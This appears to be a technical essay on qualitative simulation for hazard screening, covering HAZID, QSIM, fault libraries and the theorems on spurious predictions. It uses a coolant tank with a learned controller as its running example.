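HAZID, a program from a 1990s European research project, uses these graphs to imitate a HAZOP. *Trial of the "HAZID" Tool for Computer-Based HAZOP Emulation* (McCoy and Chung, 2001) explains how the program works. HAZID builds the graph of a plant from a library of ready-made models of pumps, vessels and other equipment. For each deviation, it searches backwards along the arrows for causes and forwards for consequences. It then removes duplicates and any scenario that is impossible with the fluids involved, such as a fire where nothing in the pipes can burn.

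McCoy and Chung tried HAZID on a gas-cleaning plant with 558 pipes, valves and other items, and it listed 367 potential hazards in 91 minutes. They were testing whether the program could read a real design and handle its size, so the trial does not show how many of the 367 were real. Earlier tests are more useful here because they compared HAZID with conventional HAZOP studies of the same plants. HAZID found between 33% and 60% of the scenarios that the teams had found, which is too few to replace a team. McCoy and Chung suggest that one engineer could run HAZID before the HAZOP meetings to catch the major problems, which seems a reasonable use.

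McCoy, Zhou and Chung (2006), in *State-Based Modelling in Hazard Identification*, give several reasons for the weakness of signed graphs. One is that the graph contains no information about the state of the equipment. Their example is a tank much like the one here, except that its controller adjusts the outlet valve. The float that measures the level can stick, the controller can be in automatic or manual mode or switched off, and the valve can jam open or shut. The arrows for the control loop are correct only when all these parts are working, but the graph keeps the same arrows after the float sticks.

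The graph has only "more" and "less" for each variable, so "more level" could mean 1.3 m instead of 1.2 m, or coolant running over the rim. The graph also can't easily represent a fault that does no harm until something else happens. If the tank had a high-level alarm that failed in March, operators might not notice until the supply pressure jumped in June. A search that follows a single chain of events will probably miss that combination.

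Other weaknesses make the list of hazards too long. For example, a jump in supply pressure raises the level, but the controller responds by closing the valve, which lowers it again. The signs alone don't show which effect is larger, so the program reports the hazard and the user has to check it. McCoy and colleagues consider this better than missing a hazard, though the checking takes time.

Batch plants, which go through a series of steps instead of running steadily, are even harder to describe. McCoy and colleagues describe a reactor in which chemicals A and B react and give off heat. The operators put in A, turn on the stirrer and the cooling water, add B slowly, wait, pump out the product and wash the reactor. If they skip the pumping or the washing, the next load of A may meet leftover B and react too early. Whether adding A is dangerous depends on what happened before, but a signed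 graph cannot represent the order of events.

The prototype CHECKOP gives each piece of equipment a state and each action a set of conditions that must hold before it starts. It then leaves out or mistimes actions and follows the consequences. When CHECKOP left out the step that opens the cooling-water valve, it warned first that the reactor could not be cooled and later that the reactor had overheated.

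McCoy and colleagues decided against QSIM because ambiguous sums make the behaviours branch until the list of them is too long to use. This is a fair objection for a plant with 558 items, but it matters much less for a tank with six constraints.

### Cutting the state space into regions

A third approach starts from exact equations and simplifies them. A system's state space is the set of all combinations of values its variables can have. For a tank described only by its level, this is a line from 0 to 2.0 m, and for a system with two variables it is part of a plane. Ashish Tiwari's method, which Gueuziec extends in his thesis, divides this space into regions according to the signs of polynomials, which are sums of terms such as 3x or x²y.

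The starting list contains the variables themselves, their rates of change and any conditions that make the system switch from one mode to another. Within a region, every polynomial on the list keeps the same sign. *Qualitative Models for the Supervision of CPS Simulations* (Gueuziec, Gallois and Boulanger, 2022) applies the idea to the Brusselator, the chemical reaction from the first section. The signs of its two rates of change divide the plane into nine pieces, one for each combination of positive, zero and negative: four regions, four stretches of border and the single point where the borders cross.

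The procedure then adds each polynomial's rate of change to the list, because the sign of that rate determines which way the system can cross a border. It skips any rate of change that is zero, already on the list, or a multiple of something on the list. If it skips them all, it stops.

For the tank with an instant valve, the procedure stops at once. The level is the only variable, so the rate of change of any polynomial in the level is a multiple of the level's own rate of change. A valve that takes time to move adds a second variable, its opening. The level's acceleration is then a mixture of two rates of change, and differentiating again gives a different mixture. Normally none of these mixtures is a multiple of an earlier one, even when all the equations are linear, so the procedure never stops. In the Brusselator, the polynomials also get longer. The rate of change of x has degree 3,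 and the next two derivatives have degrees 5 and 7.

Somebody therefore has to choose a cut-off. Gueuziec limits how many times the procedure may differentiate each starting polynomial, and uses a limit of two in his Brusselator example. An early cut-off still gives a valid, though coarser, description of the equations. Continuing for longer can take much more computation, because n polynomials can produce up to 3ⁿ regions, which is 243 for five polynomials and 59,049 for ten. Gueuziec doubts that any single cut-off is best for all systems.

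Signs alone do not distinguish a car that accelerates at 1 m/s² from one that accelerates at 100 m/s², or a tank at 1.0 m from one at 1.99 m. Gueuziec's main addition is a set of extra borders where a polynomial equals a small positive or negative number, which mark a strip on either side of the original border. In their 2022 paper, Gueuziec and colleagues used such strips to decide when a numerical simulation should take smaller steps. The simulation then needed 290 steps instead of 1,002 for similar results, although the running time fell only from 0.08 to 0.07 seconds. Somebody has to choose a number for the width of the strip, so the model is no longer purely qualitative.

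The method's biggest limitation for an early screen is that it needs the equations as explicit formulas. A trained neural network is a formula but rarely a polynomial, so engineers would have to approximate it with one and account for the approximation error. They can't do this until training is finished.

### Representing the learned controller

Whichever kind of model the engineers use, it has to represent the learned controller. How it does so affects the result more than any other choice, because the physics of a tank is familiar and the response of a trained network is not. Kuipers and McCoy et al. wrote with ordinary controllers in mind, but engineers can adapt their tools to learned ones in four ways.

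The simplest option is to keep the third constraint in the table and assume that the valve opening falls with level. This covers every controller that closes the valve as the tank fills, whether gently or abruptly, including retrained versions that still do so. The assumption takes almost no effort to apply and gives strong results. Inflow then falls with level while outflow rises, so net flow falls with level and the tank has at most one resting height. If the engineers also know that outflow exceeds inflow at 1.5 m, it must do so at every higher level too, and the screen lists overflow as impossible, even for a tank that starts at 1.8 m.

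Suppose the training data covered only levels from 0.5 m to 1.5 m. As the level rises through that range, the controller steadily closes the valve from 80% open to 20%. Above 1.5 m it had no training examples, and its output happens to climb again. The valve is 60% open at 1.8 m and stays 60% open up to the rim, which lets in more coolant than the outlet can carry away. If an operator fills the tank by hand to 1.8 m and then switches the controller on, the tank overflows.

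Every step of the screen was correct, but it missed the hazard because this controller does not match the model above 1.5 m. Ordinary testing might not reveal the mismatch either, because a tank that starts between 0.5 m and 1.5 m settles exactly as predicted.

The assumption can also fail for a controller that never reopens the valve at high levels. If the network uses earlier readings, it may choose different openings at the same level, so the opening is not a function of level. Many networks also have sharp corners in their response curves, whereas Kuipers defines "rises with" and "falls with" for smooth curves.

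A more careful option is to divide the controller's range into operating regions, each with its own constraint. Kuipers's models allow this because reaching a landmark can switch the constraints. For the tank, the engineers would add landmarks at 0.5 m and 1.5 m. The valve opening falls with level between these landmarks and can be anything from shut to fully open outside them. The engineers could also add a manual mode in which the opening stays constant, and a flat region where the valve is always fully open.

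This model includes the controller that reopens the valve. The level cannot rise past 1.5 m from below if outflow exceeds inflow at that height, and it cannot fall past 0.5 m from above if inflow exceeds outflow there. With steady pressure and a valve that responds instantly, a level that starts between these two landmarks therefore stays between them, and both hazards remain possible only if it starts outside them. The engineers can then investigate how the level could be at 1.8 m when the controller takes over. However, the model is larger and requires evidence about where each region begins and ends.

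Engineers can also learn the controller's description from data. Kuipers describes MSQUID, a method that uses a neural network to estimate a rising or falling curve from measurements, and upper and lower curves that enclose the data at a chosen confidence level. However, measurements from normal operation will probably stop at 1.5 m, and extending a falling curve from there to the rim repeats the original mistake.

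Once the controller exists, it is better to test it directly. Testing every level from 0 to 2.0 m in steps of 1 cm takes only 201 inputs and would immediately reveal the reopening valve. This is practical because the tank's controller has a single input. With ten inputs and 20 values of each, there would be about ten trillion combinations, so engineers could test only a small sample. A description learned from a sample is valid only to some level of confidence, and retraining the controller makes the description out of date.

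The last option is to assume nothing about the controller and let the valve opening vary freely between shut and fully open. This covers any network, however badly trained. It also covers a stuck sensor, an operator who takes over, and a slow valve, because these only change how the opening varies over time.

The drawback is that the model allows every hazard. From any starting level, the valve might stay open until the tank overflows or stay shut until it runs dry. The list of possible behaviours can also become very long, since the valve may open and close any number of times before either happens. Because the list contains every hazard whatever the engineers do, it cannot help them choose between two controllers.

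Modelling the controller as unconstrained is still a good way to examine the rest of the plant. Suppose the engineers choose an inlet valve that, even when fully open, passes less coolant than the outlet does at 2.0 m. The tank then cannot overflow under any controller, as long as the outlet stays clear and the supply pressure stays steady. The engineers could also fit a float switch that shuts the valve at 1.8 m regardless of the network's command. The model then needs only two regions, one with the valve free and one with it shut, and it rules out overflow if the switch works and the valve closes before the level rises the remaining 0.2 m. Neither measure prevents the tank from running dry.

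It therefore makes sense to start with the unconstrained controller and note which hazards the plant rules out. For the remaining hazards, the engineers can add assumptions one region at a time and record the evidence for each. For the tank, they might record that "falls with level" holds from 0.5 m to 1.5 m because they tested the controller at every centimetre in that range.

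## Enumerating the possible behaviours

Once the engineers have a qualitative model, they choose a starting state and run QSIM, a program that finds every state that could follow it, then every state that could follow each of those, and so on. The result is a tree, and each path from the root to the tip of a branch is one behaviour.

Kuipers demonstrates this with a U-tube, two tanks connected by a thin channel. Tank A starts full and tank B starts empty. In the model, the pressure in each tank rises with the amount of water in it, the flow through the channel rises with the difference in pressure, and the total amount of water stays constant. The model does not include the tanks' sizes or shapes.

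QSIM predicts three behaviours. The flow may stop with both tanks partly full, it may stop just as tank B becomes full, or tank B may become full while water is still flowing in. In the third case, Kuipers has tank B burst, and the program switches to a second model in which nothing pushes back against the flow, so tank A empties. Which behaviour occurs depends on the missing sizes and shapes.

### One step of QSIM

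QSIM divides time into moments at which something in the qualitative description changes, and the stretches between them. To get from one state to the next, it does four things:

1. For each variable, it lists every value that the variable could have next.
2. For each constraint, it deletes the combinations of values that break the constraint.
3. It compares constraints that share a variable, and deletes any combination that gives the variable a value the other constraint does not allow.
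4. It assembles what is left into complete states, and adds each one to the tree.

The list in step 1 is short because the variables change smoothly. A variable cannot jump over a landmark, and it cannot go from rising to falling without being steady for at least an instant. If it is rising between two landmarks, only four things can happen next. It can reach the upper landmark and keep rising, reach it and stop, stop before reaching it, or still be rising between the two when another variable changes.

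Suppose the coolant tank starts empty with its valve fully open, and the controller closes the valve as the level rises. At first, coolant flows in and none flows out, so the level rises. In the only possible next state, the level is between the bottom and the rim, outflow is rising, and inflow, net flow and the valve's opening are all falling.

The level now has the four options above. Net flow, which is positive and falling, also has four: it can reach zero and stop changing, reach zero and still be falling, stop changing while positive, or continue to fall while positive. That makes 16 combinations.

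Net flow is the rate at which the volume changes, so the level is steady when net flow is zero and rising when net flow is positive. This removes eight combinations. If the level is steady, then so are the outflow, the valve and the inflow, and net flow cannot still be falling. If the level is rising, net flow must be falling. These two facts remove four more. One of the remaining four is the state that the tank is already in, which does not count as a change. The other three are the possible outcomes:

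- The level settles below the rim.
- The level settles exactly at the rim.
- The level reaches the rim while still rising, and the tank overflows.

QSIM stops here because it does not continue past a state in which everything is steady, or past one that leaves the range of the model. (It also stops when a state repeats an earlier one, since the behaviour is then a cycle, and when time reaches infinity.)

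Kuipers and de Jong both get the same three outcomes for a tank with constant inflow. If the engineers also know, as in the previous section, that outflow exceeds inflow at 1.5 m, only the first outcome remains possible.

Almost no real tank would settle exactly at the rim, because the flows would have to balance at precisely that height. This behaviour is still worth keeping in the list, because any small disturbance to such a tank would spill coolant. The list also contains no durations, so "settles" includes a level that keeps approaching its resting height without ever reaching it.

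### The coverage guarantee

Kuipers states the main result about QSIM as the Guaranteed Coverage Theorem. If an ordinary differential equation fits the qualitative model, then for each of its solutions that begins in the given starting state, the tree contains a behaviour describing that solution.

In step 1, the program generates every next value that a smoothly changing variable could have, by the intermediate value and mean value theorems. It then deletes a state or behaviour only when it has proved an inconsistency. A real solution is never inconsistent, so its next state is always generated and never deleted. The same argument applies at every later step, so every real behaviour stays in the list. The list may also contain spurious behaviours, because the program can fail to detect an inconsistency.

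The guarantee holds only if the real system matches the model. For the tank, all six constraints must hold, the tank must start in the chosen state, and the variables must change smoothly except where the engineers have declared a switch. The theorem therefore does not cover a slow valve, or the controller in the previous section that reopens the valve above 1.5 m. A controller that updates its command once a second may also be outside the model, because its commands change in jumps.

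The word "complete" has two meanings here. Kuipers calls the set of predicted behaviours provably complete because no real behaviour is missing. De Jong, following what he describes as standard usage in the field, calls QSIM sound for that reason and *incomplete* because the set may include impossible behaviours. Readers who find either word in a screening tool's documentation should check which meaning applies.

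### Which questions the list can settle

A tree with thousands of branches is too large to check by hand, so engineers need a program to search it. Kuipers recommends temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It combines words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", with "necessarily" (in every behaviour) and "possibly" (in at least one). A model checker tests whether a statement is true of the tree.

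What a result proves about the real system depends on the kind of statement:

| Statement about the tank | Form | Can engineers prove it from the list? |
|---|---|---|
| It never overflows | In every behaviour, at every moment | Yes, if no listed behaviour overflows |
| It will run dry | In every behaviour, at some moment | Yes, if every listed behaviour runs dry |
| It can overflow | In some behaviour, at some moment | No, because the behaviour may be spurious |
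| An operator can always still prevent an overflow | At every moment, in some continuation | No, for the same reason |

The real tank must follow one of the listed behaviours, so whatever is true of all of them is true of the tank. But if the tank overflows in only some of them, the real tank may be following one of the others, and the behaviours with an overflow may not be possible. The last row is easy to misread because "always" makes it look like a statement about every behaviour, when it also depends on a "possibly".

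The claim "it never overflows" fails for a tank filling from empty, because one of the three listed behaviours is an overflow. An engineer can show that this behaviour is not spurious by finding numbers that fit the model and produce it. For example, if inflow is 10 − 2h litres per second and outflow is 2h, then at the rim, where h is 2, inflow is 6 and outflow is 4, so the tank overflows. This proves that *some* tank matching the model overflows, but the engineers' own tank may have different numbers.

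Engineers can also add statements in temporal logic to the model itself. TeQSIM, an extension of QSIM, generates only the behaviours that satisfy them, for example those in which the supply pressure jumps no more than once. This shortens the list, but the guarantee then applies only if the real pressure jumps no more than once.

### Adding faults

So far the valve, sensor and outlet have all worked. To include a fault, the engineers change the constraint that the fault violates and rerun the program.

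The original list of behaviours already covers some faults. For example, if the outlet has been partly blocked from the start, outflow still rises with level, only less steeply. If the blockage appears later, the engineers restart the simulation from the tank's state at that moment.

A sensor stuck at 1.0 m does need a new model, because the valve now stays at one setting. The tank then behaves like the one with constant inflow, which has three possible outcomes when it fills from empty. If the valve is stuck shut, inflow is zero and coolant flows out at any level above the bottom, so a half-full tank cannot stop draining before it is empty. This is the only behaviour on the list, which proves that the machine will lose its coolant unless someone intervenes.

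*Model‐based approach to automated hazard identification of chemical plants* (Catino and Ungar, 1995) describes a prototype, the Qualitative Hazard Identifier, that automates this procedure. The program has a library of general faults, such as leaks, broken filters, blocked pipes and controller failures. It compares these with a description of the plant to find every place where each fault could occur. For each possible fault, it either disturbs a variable in the original model or builds a new model, simulates the result with QSIM and checks for hazards. In the reactor section of a nitric acid plant, it identified hazards including excess pressure, excess temperature, explosion and controller saturation (a controller reaching the limit of what it can command).

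The search is exhaustive only for faults in the library. For a learned controller, the "controller failure" entry would need to be broad enough to cover a network that works well at most levels and badly at a few. The unconstrained valve from the previous section would be broad enough. The number of simulations also grows quickly when faults can combine. A plant with 20 possible faults needs 20 simulations if they occur one at a time, 190 more for pairs and 1,140 more for triples.

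### Faults in a truck's drive train

*Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues, 2015) avoids long sequences by analysing one driving situation at a time to determine how a fault changes the truck's acceleration. The method extends co-author Peter Struss's earlier work on automating FMEA. Each variable has a deviation, the sign of its actual value minus its fault-free value. A worn brake, for example, produces a deviation in braking torque, which the program passes along the drive train to the wheels.

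Dobi and colleagues' treatment of software suits learned controllers quite well. They argue that software can only cause a hazard through the physical equipment it controls, so the reason for a bad command does not matter. They need just two faults for an on/off command: it is missing or late, or it comes when it should not. For a continuous signal, the faults are "too low" and "too high". An engineer could use the same faults for a neural network without examining its internals, although the fault model would not show when the network is likely to produce them.

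For each fault and driving situation, the program reports whether a hazard will occur, may occur or will not occur. For example, a hazard may occur if the retarder, a braking device with a propeller that turns in oil, jams on while the truck is accelerating. The truck might slow down or merely accelerate less, and the signs do not determine which. Less obviously, a clutch stuck open weakens the braking, because the engine can no longer help to slow the wheels.

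Dobi and colleagues report no false positives and no false negatives for the faults and situations they modelled. They made this assessment themselves, and the tables they print are small, covering 17 single faults in each of three situations. The road was always flat and had good grip. The program produces the tables in less than a second, while a person would need several hours, but they don't claim that it finds anything an engineer could not.

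The stated justification for leaving out sequences is that hazards commonly result from a fault in one state of the system. This seems reasonable for a truck's acceleration, but somebody then has to connect the situations. The table for pulling away lists no effect for a retarder that is jammed on, because a retarder produces no torque while the wheels are still, but the table for driving lists the same fault as a possible hazard. For the coolant tank, where a command given now may cause an overflow much later, a method that follows sequences is safer.

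### How quickly the list grows

The tank filling from empty has only three behaviours, but larger systems can have too many to compute. Six variables that each have nine possible descriptions, as the level does, have 531,441 combinations, and each further variable multiplies that number by nine. Constraints remove most of these combinations, but de Jong notes that in the worst case the number of possible next states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The program may also never stop.

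One cause is that QSIM records the order of events even when the order doesn't matter. In de Jong's example, an upper tank feeds two lower ones. Either lower tank may settle first, or both may settle together, so QSIM produces three behaviours where one description would be enough. Counting ties, three unrelated events can occur in 13 orders, five in 541, and ten in more than 100 million.

The other cause is chattering, which occurs when the model does not determine whether a variable is rising, steady or falling. The program then has to consider every possible sequence of changes in direction. For example, a valve chatters when its controller is unconstrained.

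There are remedies for both. Programs can replace a chattering region with a single state that leaves the direction of change unspecified, and they can simulate parts of a system separately to avoid listing every order in which unrelated events could occur. Kuipers wrote in 2001 that these two methods had, in principle, eliminated the problem. Three years later, De Jong expected them to help to some extent but thought that large systems would remain difficult without more numerical information.

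Merging different orders of events also needs care in a safety screen. For example, whether the tank overflows depends on whether the valve closes before or after the level reaches the rim.

### Supervising life support on the space station

*Qualitative Monitoring of the Consequences of AI Solutions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tappe, Kelm and colleagues, 2023) applies a modified version of QSIM to the life support of Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station. When part of the life support fails, another program proposes new combinations of fans, valves and cooling units to switch on. The modified QSIM then predicts what each combination might lead to and picks the one with the lowest risk score.

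The test case is an invented accident. One of the two cooling cores and one of the two cabin fans have failed, leaking gas has pushed the pressure above its limit, and the hatch is closed. The cabin is at 303 K (about 30 °C). The program predicts states from the current one up to a chosen horizon. A state gets a high risk score if a variable is outside its safe limits and a lower one if a variable is still changing. The program then works back from the last states to the first, so that a step that looks harmless gets a higher score if it leads to a high-risk state.

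The table shows the scores for the five options. The totals are simple sums. The second column lists each option's eight on/off settings in the order Tappe and colleagues give for the starting configuration.

| Option | Switched on | Temperature | Humidity | Airflow | Pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supply fan, air path to core 1 | 42 | 42 | 33 | 38 | 155 |
| B | Supply fan, return fan, air path to core 1 | 42 | 42 | 44 | 44 | 172 |
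| C | Return fan, cabin fan 1, air path to core 1 | 34 | 34 | 38 | 33 | 139 |
| D | Cabin fan 1, air path to core 2 | 34 | 34 | 5 | 5 | 78 |
| E | Return fan, cabin fan 1, air path to core 2, core 2 | 42 | 42 | 38 | 33 | 155 |

Option D ranks first by a wide margin. Tappe and colleagues explain that it leaves airflow and pressure undisturbed, so the program predicts no risk from them. But on this reading, option D has the supply fan, the return fan and both cooling cores switched off in a closed cabin that is already hot and over its pressure limit, which would be a strange choice for an astronaut to make.

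The scores support this reading. In the model, the supply fan and the cores cool the cabin. Every option that uses at least one of them scores 42 for temperature, while the two that use neither score 34, which is supposed to mean less risk. A likely reason is that cooling counteracts the heat from the astronauts and the program cannot determine which is stronger, so it predicts more possible futures, including more bad ones. Without cooling, there is less ambiguity. A score of this kind can therefore favour an option because its behaviour is easy to predict, even if the prediction is that conditions in the cabin will steadily worsen. It is safer to check whether every predicted behaviour of an option stays within limits, and to treat options that fail this check as undecided.

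Tappe and colleagues write that they are still working on measuring how effective the predictions are, and no later study seems to have reported the result. The study is also weaker evidence about learned controllers than its title suggests. AutoConf, the program supervised in the study, writes the fault as a logical formula and gives it to a solver, so engineers can trace its proposals in a way they can't trace a neural network's output. Tappe and colleagues planned to use the method later with reinforcement learning, to steer a network away from risky actions during training.

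Computing time grows quickly as options and variables are added. With five options, the program examined 2,066 states in under 30 seconds. With ten, it examined almost four times as many, roughly 7,700, in about 100 seconds. Adding one variable, such as the pressure at another point in the air ducts, raised the time to about 240 seconds. That delay hardly matters during design and may be acceptable when controlling a cabin that warms slowly, but it is too long to stop a robot arm that is about to hit someone.

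These times already depend on a short prediction horizon, which Tappe and colleagues chose because they think immediate dangers matter most and later decisions can correct slower ones. The coverage guarantee does not extend past that horizon. If QSIM stopped one step after the coolant tank began to fill, the list would contain only "between bottom and rim, rising", and not the overflow. Stopping early is defensible if the program runs again after every event and there is still time to act, but it can hide a hazard when the screen is done only once, before the machine is built.

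### A newer simulator, and a test of language models

Gusicuma and Freitas (2026), in *MechReasoner*, built a qualitative simulator that uses models of individual components, an older approach than QSIM's. It lists every state that the constraints allow and every permitted change between states. They checked it against 72 numerical simulations of 18 electrical, mechanical and thermal mechanisms. These simulations produced 341 different configurations and changes of state, and the qualitative simulator allowed all of them.

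A check like this is worth doing with any screening program, because a theorem about an algorithm does not rule out bugs in the code. The check can reveal behaviours that the program wrongly left out, but not spurious ones that it included. It also cannot reveal an effect missing from both the numerical and the qualitative model.

Gusicuma and Freitas then put 1,120 questions to nine language models and used the simulator to mark the answers. The models had to reason from the constraints without tools. Some questions asked whether a sequence of events was possible, and others whether one condition always led to another. GPT-5.5 did best, with 60.9% correct, followed by o3 with 32.2%. GPT-5.5 scored 76.1% on the simplest quarter of the questions and 38.0% on the most complex. One of the mechanisms had 3,888 possible changes of state, and an answer of "always" can be wrong because the model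 overlooked a single one.

Newer models, or the same models with the ability to write and run code, may do better. But a conventional program can already enumerate the cases without skipping any, so there is little reason to use a language model for this. A model could more usefully draft the constraints from a description of the plant, as long as an engineer checks each one before the program runs.

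## Separating real hazards from impossible predictions

A list that covers every real behaviour can also contain spurious ones, which no system matching the model can show. Each spurious hazard takes time to investigate, and after a few, people may stop taking the list seriously. De Jong writes that spurious predictions and the sheer number of behaviours have seriously compromised the use of qualitative simulation on realistic systems. Hofbaur and Dourdoumas (1999) write that spurious behaviours can make it very difficult, if not impossible, to simulate a system with more than two state variables.

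### The mass on a spring

The standard example is a block on a frictionless table, joined to a wall by a spring. Its position x is zero where the spring is relaxed. The model specifies only that the block's acceleration falls as x rises and is zero when x is zero. Someone pulls the block out to x₀ and lets go. Any such block would actually return to exactly x₀ and repeat the same motion forever.

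Kuipers worked through this example by hand while developing QSIM. After one full swing he got three behaviours: the block stops short of x₀, returns exactly to it, or goes past it. He first thought this was a bug, then realised it came from a limitation in the mathematics of qualitative simulation. The same ambiguity recurs on later swings, so the predictions soon include blocks whose swings grow for a while and then shrink. Fouché and Kuipers (1990), in *An Assessment of Current Qualitative Simulation Techniques*, counted three behaviours after one swing and 26 after two, and only one of them is real.

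QSIM's basic checks compare each state only with the one before it, so they cannot rule out a growing swing. To do that, the program has to compare the end of the swing with its start, several states earlier.

Conservation of energy makes that comparison possible. Let v be the velocity and −f(x) the acceleration, where f is any rising curve that passes through zero. Let F(x) be the area under f between 0 and x. Multiplying the acceleration by v gives

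d/dt (½v²) = −f(x)·v = −dF/dt

so ½v² + F(x) never changes. The block is at rest both at x₀ and at the end of the swing, so F must have the same value at both points. Since F keeps increasing as x moves away from zero, the block must be back at x₀. The argument needs no numbers, and the spring doesn't have to be linear.

Fouché and Kuipers turned this reasoning into a filter that compares the sign of the change in kinetic energy over a stretch of behaviour with the sign of the work done by the forces. In the shrinking swing, the block is at rest at both ends although the spring has done positive net work on it. In the growing swing, the block is still moving when it passes x₀ although the spring has done no net work. The filter deletes both and leaves the real behaviour.

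The engineer has to tell this filter which forces conserve energy, and a mistake is dangerous in an AI-controlled machine. For example, a learned controller that steadies a crane's load but reacts slightly late may push the load in the direction it is already moving, which makes the swing grow. If the engineer leaves the motor's force out of the energy balance, the filter deletes this real hazard. Including the force as one that can add or remove energy keeps the growing swing on the list, because the sign of the force's work is then unknown.

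### Why spurious behaviours cannot all be removed

After the spring case, researchers found several more kinds of spurious behaviour. In one of the simplest, a model contains the constraint A + Z = A. Z must then be zero, but a program that checks only signs accepts other values of Z whenever A is not zero. Yılmaz and Say (2006), in *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation*, point out that these discoveries were good news for users, because showing that a behaviour is spurious requires a proof that it breaks some law, and a programmer can turn that proof into a new filter.

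In 1993, Kuipers listed as an open question whether enough filters could remove every spurious behaviour, and by 2001 he suspected that they could not. Say and Akın proved him right in 2003. They showed that any simulator that uses QSIM's language for models and behaviours, and never loses a real behaviour, will list a spurious behaviour for at least one model. The theorem covers every such program, not only QSIM with more filters.

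The literature usually states the result as "no simulator is both sound and complete". It uses these words as de Jong does, calling a list sound if it includes every real behaviour and complete if it includes no spurious ones. The usage comes from logic, since Kuipers treats a run of QSIM as a proof that one of the listed behaviours will happen. The proof is sound because its conclusion is true, and incomplete because a shorter list would have been a stronger conclusion. Safety engineers call a hazard list complete when it includes every hazard, so they may wrongly take the result to mean that QSIM misses hazards.

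### A sketch of the proof

The proof relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of finding a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has whole-number solutions. For example, x² + y² = 25 has the solution x = 3, y = 4, while x² + y² = 3 has none. These two equations are easy to decide, but Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no program can give the right answer for every such equation.

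Say and Akın showed how to translate these equations into qualitative models. Yılmaz and Say later found a version that needs only one set of constraints:

1. Write the equation as constraints. A positive constant that equals its own square must be 1, and 1 + 1 gives 2, so the model can express exact whole numbers. The unknowns are constants, and the model leaves their sizes open.
2. Add a clock that follows sin t. It first returns to zero at t = π, and the simulation ends there.
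3. For each unknown X, add a wave that follows sin(Xt). At t = π this wave is zero if X is a whole number, and not otherwise.
4. Square the waves, add the squares, divide the sum by the clock, and require the result to stay finite. At t = π the clock is zero, so the result becomes infinite unless every wave is zero as well.

The model therefore has a possible behaviour only if the equation has a whole-number solution. The proof deals separately with solutions that contain zeros, and with positive and negative unknowns. A perfect simulator would print a behaviour when there is a solution and report a contradiction when there is none, but this would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which no program can do. A simulator that must not lose a real behaviour has to keep every behaviour it cannot rule out, so for some equations without solutions it keeps spurious ones.

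### Smaller vocabularies

Yılmaz and Say then proved that the problem remains in the simpler modelling languages listed in the table.

| Constraints allowed | Can the model switch to other constraints during a run? | Further restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, constants | Yes | None |
| Sums, products, constants | Yes | Every variable starts at an exactly known value, and none is ever negative |
| Sums, constants, rates of change | Yes | No variable jumps when the constraints switch |
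| Sums, products, constants, rates of change | No | None |

For the first three, they used the constraints to imitate a simple computer. A perfect simulator could then tell whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing's result on the halting problem rules out.

None of these languages includes "rises with" or "falls with", so the problem does not come from curves whose exact shape is unspecified. The results also apply to semi-quantitative models, so adding numerical ranges can rule out many individual behaviours but cannot remove the problem entirely.

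The coolant tank's six constraints use sums, rates of change and rising or falling curves, with no products or switching, a combination that is not in the table. If the engineers divide the controller's range at 0.5 m and 1.5 m, they add switching, and the constraint language then includes one for which a perfect simulator is impossible. But the theorem shows only that *some* models in the language produce spurious behaviours. Each of the three outcomes for the tank filling from empty occurs for some choice of numbers. The previous section gave numbers that produce the overflow. With the same outflow of 2h litres per second, an inflow of 8 − 2h brings the level to rest exactly at the rim, and 6 − 2h brings it to rest at 1.5 m.

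Yılmaz and Say do not think their results are very bad news in practice. Nobody would use a qualitative simulator on a model as precise as the ones in their proofs, and the spurious behaviours that bother users are ones that a better filter could remove.

In *Provably Spurious Qualitative Simulation Predictions That Just Won't Go Away*, Taşdemir and Say show that no single program can remove all of those either. They consider simulators that never lose a real behaviour, always respond in finite time and never retract what they have printed. For each one, they construct a model that contains a copy of the simulator and does the opposite of what the copy predicts. The simulator prints a spurious behaviour for this model, though many other simulators could easily refute it. Some other spurious behaviours take exponentially long to refute. Taşdemir and Say admit that a sensible user would not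 normally submit such models.

Their paper also mentions a more ordinary source of spurious entries, which is that QSIM sometimes adds states to the tree and deletes them much later, when it finds that none of their continuations is possible. If someone stops a run early, the list may therefore include behaviours that a longer run would have removed.

Engineers can also run two simulators with different filters on the same model. If both simulators are guaranteed to keep every real behaviour, then a behaviour that only one of them predicts is impossible for that model, and the engineers can delete it.

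### Adding filters

A filter is safe if it deletes a behaviour only after proving that the behaviour contradicts the model. Not all of QSIM's optional filters meet this standard. Fouché and Kuipers compared several filters on a spring with friction, counting behaviours up to the fourth, seventh and tenth changes in the qualitative description.

| Technique | Up to 4th | Up to 7th | Up to 10th | Can it delete a real behaviour? |
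|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic QSIM | 56 | Too many | Too many | No |
| Assumptions about curvature | 4 | 60 | Too many | Yes, if a curve has an unusual shape |
| Ignoring whether acceleration is rising or falling | 2 | 7 | 50 | No |
| The same, plus a ban on paths that cross themselves | 2 | 5 | 15 | No, if the laws of motion do not change over time |
| The same, plus the energy filter instead of the ban | 2 | 3 | 4 | No, if the user classifies the forces correctly |

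Curvature assumptions reduce the first count from 56 to 4, but Fouché and Kuipers explain that the variations in acceleration are real, though they occur only if the spring or the friction follows an unusual curve. Ruling out such curves may be acceptable for a steel spring, but a learned controller's response can easily follow one, so this filter is a poor choice for a safety screen. Ignoring the direction of acceleration shortens the list without assuming anything about the curves, because the program merges behaviours that differ only in that direction.

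The rule that paths cannot cross extends the first section's argument that, with an instant valve, the tank level could not rise through 1.0 m and later fall back through it. With a slow valve, the engineers can plot level against valve opening. If the same pair of values always leads to the same next step, the path can meet itself only by forming a closed loop. The filter doesn't work on this plot if the supply pressure varies or the controller remembers earlier readings, because the same level and opening can then lead to different next steps.

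*Improved Infinity Filtering in Qualitative Simulation* (Say, 1998) discusses another unsafe option, the "analytic-function" constraint. It deletes any behaviour in which a variable is constant for a while and changes at some other time. The coolant valve does this if the controller keeps it fully open below 0.5 m and then starts to close it. The constraint would delete every such behaviour, including any that ends in an overflow.

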